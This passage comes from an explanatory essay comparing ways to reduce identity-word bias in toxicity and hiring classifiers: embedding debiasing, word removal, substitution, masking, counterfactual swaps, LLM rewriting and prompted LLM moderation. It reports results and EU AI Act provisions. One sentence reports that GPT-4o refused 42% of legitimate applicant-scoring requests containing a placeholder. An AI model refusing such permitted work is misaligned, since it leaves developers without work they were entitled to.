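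Gonen and Goldberg took the words that were most biased before debiasing and tested whether the new vectors still separated the male-biased words from the female-biased ones. In one test, they clustered 1,000 words into two groups by similarity alone. In the other, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the gender bias of 4,000 more.

| Test | Bias set to zero: before | After | Retrained GloVe: before | After |
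|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct guesses for new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Much of the bias survives because removing the gender direction barely changes how similar words are to each other. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.50, and each has a component of 0.2 in the gender direction. Removing that component lowers their dot product by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, to 0.46. It also shortens both vectors, so the product of their lengths falls to 0.96 and the new cosine is 0.46 / 0.96, or about 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

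These percentages describe extreme cases, since the test words included "sassy" and "burly", and an average word would probably reveal less. They also don't measure the effect of substitution, which leaves the vectors unchanged, so a classifier trained on altered text can still use all of their original associations. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn from biased hiring data to favour men based on stereotyped words alone, and extend that preference to similar words.

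A developer who checks only with a linear classifier could wrongly conclude that the identity information has gone. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used a more thorough method than word replacement, repeatedly training a linear classifier to find gender in GloVe vectors and removing the information it used. Afterwards, a linear classifier identified gender with only 49% accuracy, but a small neural network reached 85%. *Shielded Representations* reports 94% for the same method with a different non-linear classifier.

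### Identity words in live text

A classifier can respond to a gender word that was absent from its training text. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on biographies with the gender words removed, then gave it unaltered biographies. Its attention to "she" was much higher than that of a network trained on the full text. They attribute this to the word vectors, which let a network apply what it has learned to words it did not see in training.

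NLPGuard has the same mismatch, because it alters the training comments but leaves the comments the classifier later receives unaltered. A website could also make the replacement at prediction, just before it classifies each comment. Consider the sentence "A Muslim moved in next door", with "person" as the replacement:

| Where the website replaces words | Word in the training data | Word the classifier receives | Main weakness |
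|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | person | Muslim | the pretrained model may supply its own associations |
| Training and prediction | person | person | the classifier can't tell whether a comment attacks a protected group |
| Prediction only | Muslim | person | the classifier may have learned proxy words from skewed data |

If identity words are also replaced at prediction time, two comments that differ only in a word that becomes "person" get the same score, whatever the classifier has learned. Replacing the words only in the training text can't guarantee this.

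Two comments that differ only in an identity word are guaranteed the same score only if both words are always replaced with the same term. If the replacements are random neighbours, swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" can still change the score, and the same comment can get different scores when submitted twice. The guarantee also covers only the words on the list, so a new spelling or a forgotten plural will pass through unchanged.

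*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested name replacement in language models that score job applicants in Japan. Women scored 0.139 points higher than men when the applications included names. Replacing the names with a placeholder at prediction time reduced the difference by 0.135 points. The applications for men and women were then identical, so any remaining difference could only be noise. Real applications contain proxy words for gender too, so replacing names would probably reduce the difference by less. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it. An ordinary word such as "applicant" might cause fewer refusals, but a developer would have to test that.

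For comment moderation, replacing identity words at prediction has a bigger drawback, because the classifier can no longer detect that "No Muslim should live in this town" attacks a protected group. Mistakes in the word list also matter more. Changing "black" to "person" in a comment about a black desk adds a little noise in training, but at prediction it can change the score of a user's comment. The website should at least show moderators the original wording.

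Neither Badjatiya and colleagues nor Greco and colleagues compared the three arrangements. Prediction-only replacement is worth testing because it needs no retraining, and because a classifier trained with the identity words may rely less on proxies for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues' network relied more on "women" when it was trained without pronouns.

### New protected words after removal

Greco and colleagues also tried NLPGuard on company reviews and political posts. They ran only sentence removal and word removal, which had worked best on Wikipedia comments, so there are no substitution results for either dataset. The table shows how many of the most influential words referred to protected characteristics, with the number left over from the original classifier in brackets.

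| Words examined | Before | After sentence removal | After word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reviews, top 400 toxic words | 76 (19%) | 16 (8 original) | 19 (11 original) |
| Political posts, top 200 negative words | 16 (8%) | 8 (2 original) | 16 (2 original) |
| Political posts, top 200 positive words | 11 (6%) | 5 (1 original) | 11 (2 original) |

On the company reviews, removal cut reliance from 19% to 4% or 5%. The political posts were about 200,000 tweets and Reddit comments on India's 2019 election, which the classifier sorted into negative, neutral and positive. Word removal eliminated 14 of the 16 original negative words and nine of the 11 positive ones, but 14 new negative words and nine new positive ones replaced them. The F1 score was 0.96 before and after, so it didn't reveal the problem.

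Chance can't explain why all 14 new words are protected. If about 8% of influential words are protected, filling 14 empty places at random should bring in about one protected word.

One likely cause is that Greco and colleagues altered each class separately, deleting the protected words on the negative list only from negative posts and those on the positive list only from positive posts. Suppose a word occurs in 300 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive posts. Deleting it from the negative ones raises the positive share of the posts that contain it from 20% to 50%. The word could then disappear from the negative list and turn up on the positive list as "new". Comparing the lists would show how often this happened. One-sided deletion can't be the whole explanation, because sentence removal was just as one-sided and still halved the totals. The posts' topic may also have contributed, since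 posts about an Indian election probably contain many words for religious groups.

The disappointing result comes from the better-controlled experiment, in which Greco and colleagues trained both the original sentiment classifier and the altered ones. The company-review test started from the downloaded toxicity classifier, so it has the same weakness as the Wikipedia test.

After retraining, a developer should make a new list of influential words instead of checking only the old one. If new protected words appear, a second round of changes may help, though it will alter more text and could make other protected words influential. The changes should apply to every class.

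### The dispute over fairness through unawareness

These results matter for the ethical question of whether hiding protected characteristics makes a decision fair. Greco and colleagues argue that a language classifier shouldn't rely on protected characteristics, just as an automatic system shouldn't decide on loans by racial background. Their argument concerns how the system reaches a decision. A person turned down because of her religion has a complaint even if her religious group does as well as others on average.

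The approach has had practical successes. Orchestras hired a more diverse mix of men and women after they began holding auditions behind a curtain, and deleting gender words in *Bias in Bios* narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. But De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the sound of a candidate's shoes can reveal gender through the curtain, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Proxy words in a text give similar clues, and there are far more of them.

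Critics object that hiding a trait from a classifier doesn't equalise its error rates across groups. Suppose a classifier gets no religious words as input, and wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments that contain "attack" and 2% of other harmless comments. If "attack" appears in 30% of harmless comments about Muslims, because many discuss the news, the classifier wrongly flags 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4% of them. If it appears in only 5% of harmless comments about other groups, the classifier wrongly flags 2.9% of those, less than half the rate for comments about Muslims. Ravfogel and colleagues, who want classifiers to be oblivious to protected traits, accept that obliviousness doesn't in general produce equal error rates, although they find that the two tend to occur together.

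Hiding the trait can also make such a gap impossible to measure, because calculating each group's error rate requires knowing who belongs to the group or whom a comment is about. This is a decisive reason not to delete the information everywhere, but a developer can hide it from the classifier and keep it for testing. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed pronouns from the classifier's input and used them to calculate the gender gaps.

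Alexander and colleagues worry that removing every trace of gender from a recommendation letter treats identity as something a person can switch off, and may hide experiences that count in an applicant's favour. They also worry that it could give an institution an excuse not to change how it selects people.

### NLPGuard's premise about regulation

Greco and colleagues justify NLPGuard partly by predicting that regulations will prohibit models from learning from protected attributes. The European Union's AI Act contains no such general ban. Its Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to examine their datasets for bias and correct it (van Bekkum, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, 2024). For many systems this duty doesn't apply yet, because an amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

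The same amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). These categories, defined in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the exception also covers providers and deployers (users) of other AI systems, subject to strict safeguards. It could therefore apply to a comment filter, which probably isn't high-risk.

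The premise is currently wrong about the EU. The Act requires some developers to look for bias and lets them use sensitive data when there is no alternative. It doesn't permit them to reject applicants because of their religion, which discrimination law still restricts. The GDPR also protects data about identifiable people. NLPGuard's list consists of words, and the word "Muslim" in a general remark about Muslims doesn't reveal any particular person's religion.

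The exception is controversial. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* gives the main argument for it, which is that organisations struggle to find discrimination when they can't use the relevant data. But stored sensitive data can leak or be abused, and having it doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a fair system. The digital-rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for such data.

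A developer may use the Article 4a exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. Artificial sentences such as "Being gay is great" can often show whether a classifier reacts to an identity word, so a developer who only needs that test probably can't rely on the exception. But checking whether the classifier wrongly flags comments by members of an ethnic minority more often requires real comments and some information about who wrote them.

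## Choosing between substitution and its alternatives

Every way of altering the training data leaves some bias behind, so the choice depends on what the classifier must still be able to do and how much checking the developer can do. One reason to prefer deletion to substitution is that it reduced reliance on protected words more in Greco and colleagues' tests. The table compares substitution with the other options.

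| Option | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal | the wording of all other examples | every example that mentions a listed word | training data |
| Word removal | the rest of the sentence | the group, and often the grammar | a good word list |
| Masking | the fact that the sentence mentions a group | which group it is | a good word list |
| Neighbour substitution | the rough subject and much of the skew | a reliable meaning | checking neighbours and sentences |
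| Hypernym replacement | the fact that the sentence is about a person | the group, if the search works | correcting the hypernyms |
| Added neutral examples | all the original text | nothing | finding or writing harmless sentences |
| Counterfactual swaps | a group name in each sentence | some facts and some correct labels | matched word lists and label checks |
| Rewriting by a language model | fluent grammar | the original wording | computing time and human checks |
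| Changes to the model | all the original text | sometimes accuracy | control over how the model trains |
| A prompted language model | the live comment as written | control over what the model has learned | computing time for every comment |

### Masking

A placeholder has all the skew of the words it replaces. By the earlier Wikipedia estimates, 51% of the comments where it replaced "gay" or "Muslim" would be toxic. This may do little harm if the website masks only its training data, because live comments never contain the placeholder. But a hypernym such as "person" appears in many harmless live comments, so its added skew affects them.

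Masking identity words in live comments as well as in the training text treats all listed groups alike, but every harmless comment that mentions one of them then contains a placeholder the classifier associates with toxicity. A site that masks both should also add harmless training examples containing the placeholder.

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tested masking on English posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. To find the words, they started from pointwise mutual information:

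PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c))]

Here t is a word or part of a word and c is the hateful class. The fraction is the hateful share of posts containing t divided by the hateful share of all posts. For "gay" in the Wikipedia data it would be 58% / 9.6%, or about 6, and for "homosexual" about 4. This score accounts for the size of each class, so it avoids the main fault of Badjatiya and colleagues' counting method.

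Ramponi and Tonelli averaged the rescaled scores over the four platforms, and two annotators sorted the top 200 items. The annotators separated slurs from neutral names for groups, such as "muslim", and they separated general abuse, such as "idiots", from words with no obvious link to hate, such as "people". Their kappa was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements. Sorting words this way would fix a weakness of NLPGuard, whose Identifier can put slurs and neutral names on the same list.

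The team then trained BERT classifiers and tested them on the platform that supplied the training posts and on the others. They measured fairness by the false alarms on posts containing neutral identity words. Masking gave fairer results than all the baselines on every platform, but it lowered accuracy on unfamiliar platforms, probably because hateful posts mention minorities more often than other posts do, so masking also hides some useful evidence.

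### Adding examples

Adding harmless sentences does not change the original comments or their labels. In Badjatiya and colleagues' template test, this worked about as well as the best WordNet level. The main difficulty used to be finding enough suitable sentences, but a language model can now write them.

Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, compared generated posts with much simpler edits. They started with 1,000 labelled social media posts and aimed to add 30,000 more. Language models wrote hateful and harmless posts. In some runs, the posts had to be about a given kind of target, such as religion or age. A classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts then filtered out any that didn't seem to match their intended label.

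The simple edits replaced words with synonyms, inserted words, swapped them or deleted them, each in a quarter of the new posts. The table shows F1 scores for the hateful class, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | All posts | Posts about religion | Posts about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original posts | 0.652 | 0.485 | 0.545 |
| Original posts repeated | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.555 |
| Simple edits added | 0.714 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
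| Posts by Llama 3.1 8B added, target named | 0.701 | 0.589 | 0.620 |

The simple edits beat every set of generated posts overall and for six of the seven kinds of target (all but age). But many of the margins were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest generator also had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better.

The result only weakly supports substitution. The edits didn't specifically target identity words, and the scores don't measure how often the classifier flagged harmless mentions of a group. Repeating the original posts also helped with religion, so part of the benefit may come from longer training.

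### Counterfactual swaps

Swapping "gay" with "straight" spreads the association with toxicity across both words rather than removing it. Suppose "gay" occurs in 639 comments, 368 of them toxic, and "straight" in 300, 10 of them toxic (the figures for "straight" are invented). If a script swaps the words in a random half of the comments, each word ends up in about 470 comments, 40% of them toxic. The classifier is then less likely to treat the groups differently, but "straight" has become a sign of toxicity too. Swapping therefore suits a developer who wants equal performance across groups better than one who wants the classifier to ignore sexual orientation.

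First names make gender swaps harder. An earlier method left "he" unchanged when it referred to a named person, so a sentence about Tom, a successful executive, kept its male pronoun. Because that method also added the altered text to the original, it could strengthen the link between "he" and "executive".

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues also swapped names in *It's All in the Name*. They paired the 2,500 most common male and female names in American records by similarity in both frequency and how strongly they indicated gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, which both men and women use. If they had matched only on gender, the common name James could be paired with the rare name Sybil, which would then appear mostly in sentences that had been about men.

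In one experiment, researchers swapped gendered words in a random half of the documents, which avoided duplicating the text, and trained new word embeddings on the result. Before the swaps, the most gender-biased words formed clusters that largely matched gender. Afterwards, a measure of that match fell by 58% for embeddings trained on news and 39% for those trained on Wikipedia. A classifier could still tell male-biased from female-biased words with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia. The experiment tested only embeddings, so it doesn't show how much the swaps would help a toxicity classifier.

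The method also needs pairs of identity words, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that strict pairs leave out non-binary people. Religion is harder to pair because religions have no natural opposites, and five of them allow 20 possible swaps if each pair can be swapped in either direction. Labels also need checking when the identity word in an insult is swapped.

#### Edits that change the label

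Another kind of counterfactual edit changes a hateful post just enough to make it harmless and relabels it, to teach the classifier which part made the post hateful. But if the edit removes or replaces the identity word, the classifier may learn to associate the word itself with hate.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained classifiers with and without such edits. They tested them on real posts that contain identity words and on HateCheck, using only the sentences about women for the sexism classifiers. These are the results for BERT:

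| Test | False alarms, original data | False alarms, with edits | Missed cases, original data | Missed cases, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

False alarms rose in three of the four BERT tests and in all four tests of a simpler word-counting classifier. Part of the rise may have come from the new classifiers flagging more posts of every kind, since they also missed fewer real cases. But on HateCheck, the BERT classifiers trained only on edits to identity or gender words had the most false alarms, which fits the idea that they learned to treat those words as grounds for flagging a post. Mixing in other edits, such as inserting a negation, reduced the problem.

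The exception, hate speech on HateCheck, may have a similar explanation. The edits for that classifier were varied, and after training on them it correctly labelled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful.

Developers who use substitution can create these edits by accident. Suppose a developer audits the altered sentences, decides that "No person should live in this town" is no longer hateful, and relabels it as neutral. If the original sentence, "No Muslim should live in this town", also stays in the training set, the two examples have opposite labels and differ only in the word "Muslim". Discarding the altered sentence is safer than relabelling it.

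### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can fix some of the problems that fixed word lists cause. Görge and colleagues built a swapping program that first skips sentences that seem historical or political, where a swap could produce a false statement, and calculates how many swaps it needs to balance the groups. A language model chooses the replacement from a word list 80% of the time, and the program picks one at random otherwise. A language model then checks the new sentence for grammar and factual errors.

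They measured balance with a demographic representation score:

DR = ½ × Σ |share of group g − 1/M|

M is the number of groups, and a score of 0 means that the text mentions all groups equally often. The English text contained 235,461 female words and 592,243 male words, or 28.4% and 71.6%. Each share is 21.6 percentage points from 50%, so the score is 0.216. One person also judged 100 sentences for each method and characteristic.

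| Characteristic | DR before | DR, simple swaps | DR, checked swaps | Correct decisions, simple swaps | Correct decisions, checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

Leaving a sentence alone could also be the correct decision. The checked swaps were better in both respects for gender, but for age and religion they made few changes and barely affected the balance.

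Görge and colleagues attribute the difference to how people use the words. "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he", but writers seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters to the subject. The 6% for simple religious swaps suggests that neighbour substitution may also work poorly for religious terms, since it too can replace one religion with another without checking the rest of the sentence.

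Better data didn't reliably produce less biased models. Görge and colleagues removed 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences, applied the gender swaps and continued training three language models on the result. They also trained each model on a similar amount of unaltered text, to separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of extra training. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B:

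| Further training | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | BBQ (ideal 0) | "Male" jobs (ideal 0) | "Female" jobs (ideal 0) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.112 | 0.290, male | 0.211, female | 0.600 |
| Unaltered text | 0.603 | 0.016 | 0.304, male | 0.100, female | 0.536 |
| Simple swaps | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.138, female | 0.349, female | 0.540 |
| Checked swaps | 0.625 | 0.077 | 0.026, male | 0.245, female | 0.546 |

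CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, and BBQ tests for bias in answers to questions. For the two job columns, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …". The word after each number shows which gender the model favoured.

Both kinds of swap seem to reduce bias on the two standard benchmarks compared with the original model, but training on unaltered text reduced it more. The swaps clearly helped only with stereotypically male jobs and made results worse for stereotypically female ones, probably because the program replaced male words with female ones but not the reverse.

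These results come from text-generating models, and a classifier might respond differently. They still show why a test of altered data needs a control trained on the unaltered text. NLPGuard's toxicity experiment had no such control.

#### Context-CDA

Context-CDA, the method in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026), swaps the gender words in a sentence and then prompts Llama 3 8B to rewrite the whole sentence with more context. It then uses the smaller model that will be trained on these sentences to measure uncertainty about each one's meaning, and discards the most uncertain 30%.

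| Version | BERT, stereotype score | BERT, language score | GPT-2, stereotype score | GPT-2, language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful continuation above a meaningless one. Plain swaps lowered BERT's language score by 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by only one.

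The reduction in bias was much less impressive. BERT's stereotype score fell by only 2.2 points, and Context-CDA reduced bias no more than plain swaps did on the task of guessing occupations from biographies. Parihar and colleagues also list higher language scores for several methods that change the model, but their untreated GPT-2 scores ten points or more below most of those methods. The published figures probably come from different set-ups, which makes the comparison unreliable.

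A developer who only needs a classifier may not care much about language scores. The rewriting could still help by producing cleaner sentences, but the language model could also soften an insult or add a new stereotype at many points, so the audit has to cover the whole sentence, not just the replaced word.

### Changing the model instead of the data

Greco and colleagues compared word removal with two methods that leave the training text unchanged. They applied INLP, the method from *Null It Out*, to BERT's internal vectors. The other method, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), penalizes a model during training for attending too narrowly to particular words.

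The test used 393,423 online biographies. For each occupation, a BERT classifier predicted whether a biography described someone in that occupation. The table combines the results for nurses, attorneys, journalists and physicians. The word counts are totals over the four classifiers' lists of 400 influential words, and the F1 scores are averages.

| Method | Influential gender words | All influential protected words | Macro F1 |
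|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 117 | 0.926 |
| Word removal | 4 | 69 | 0.925 |
| INLP | 4 | not tested | 0.704 |
| EAR | 6 | 87 | 0.925 |

Word removal did at least as well as the others on these totals, but the gender counts are too small to tell the methods apart. The result for all protected words is more informative, though it varied by occupation. For physicians, EAR raised the count from 24 to 28, while word removal lowered it to 16.

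Greco and colleagues report that INLP reduced accuracy by 10% on average, but the average loss calculated from their own figures is 22 points. Some of this loss may come from freezing BERT. They trained only a final layer for INLP but the whole network for the other methods, and they report no test of a frozen BERT without INLP.

INLP requires a gender label for every biography, and the dataset had no labels for religion or race. EAR needs neither labels nor a word list, but the developer can't choose which characteristics it affects. Word removal lets the developer choose, which matters when a task legitimately depends on one characteristic but not the others.

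Greco and colleagues left neighbour and hypernym substitution out of this comparison. Tests of these two methods have used convolutional networks and BERT-style classifiers, so the results may not carry over to the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026.

### Does a prompted language model make retraining unnecessary?

A developer can now ask a general language model whether a comment is hateful instead of training a classifier, which may solve much of the original problem. Wang and Song tested four such models on HateCheck in September 2026, and the weakest had a balanced accuracy of 0.953. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, so this model wrongly flagged at most about 9% of the harmless sentences. Sen and colleagues' BERT classifier, trained on original data, wrongly flagged 24%. However, HateCheck has been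 public for years, and its sentences may have been in the newer models' training data.

The models still didn't treat all groups alike. Among 325 hateful templates, changing only the group reversed the verdict in the following shares:

| Model | Templates with a reversed verdict | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 34 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 7 |
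| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 3 |

Most of the uneven treatment consisted of missed attacks, especially attacks on women. Differences in false alarms largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

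A low reversal rate doesn't make a model the best choice either. MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the most consistent across groups, but it wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. It also reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its errors, so sending only low-confidence cases to human moderators would miss most of those errors.

Retraining on altered comments can't fix a model that the developer doesn't train. Replacing "women" with "people" before the model reads a comment would remove some reversals but hide which group the comment targets. If the developer used the model to label training data for a cheaper classifier, the classifier would learn the same inconsistent labels. The developer can instead run the same sentences with different group names through several models and choose one that is accurate and consistent.

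For many websites, this will be less work than retraining a classifier on substituted text. Retraining still makes sense when the volume of comments makes a large model too expensive, comments must stay on the organization's own computers, or the prompted models fail the audit. Wang and Song tested models from four Chinese providers on English sentences, so a site that uses another model or language needs its own test.

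### Choosing for a particular task

Sentence removal is usually the wrong choice for a small dataset. Greco and colleagues warn that it can discard most of the examples when the listed words are common, as "he" and "she" are in biographies, and they recommend word removal instead. Adding harmless examples is also practical. If 12 of 1,000 comments mention Muslims and nine of those are toxic, adding 78 harmless comments that mention Muslims lowers the toxic share of that group to 10%. A language model can draft them and a person can check them in an hour or so. Neighbour copies are a poor way to enlarge the dataset. With only 1,000 labelled comments, the developer should first try a prompted model and use the comments to test it.

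If the task needs the group's name, it should stay in both the training data and the live comments. A classifier for strictly defined hate speech needs the name, and so does a charity that counts attacks by target. Adding neutral examples is the safest starting point. Swapping one protected group for another can help when the attack is explicit and the label stays correct, but the charity would also have to change its target labels. If the classifier needs only the type of characteristic, a placeholder such as "religious group" is enough. The developer can still remove words for characteristics that are irrelevant to the task.

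In a language with few lexical resources, masking or removing identity words is better than either substitution. Neighbours require embeddings trained on plenty of text, and hypernyms require a wordnet that covers identity words. Masking needs only a word list, which fluent speakers can write and then extend by ranking the words in the labelled comments by PMI. The list should include plurals, case endings and informal spellings. A language model can suggest more words for the speakers to check, though Görge and colleagues tested their list-writing method only in English. Masking with a placeholder avoids choosing a new noun, but the surrounding words may still reveal the original's gender or number.
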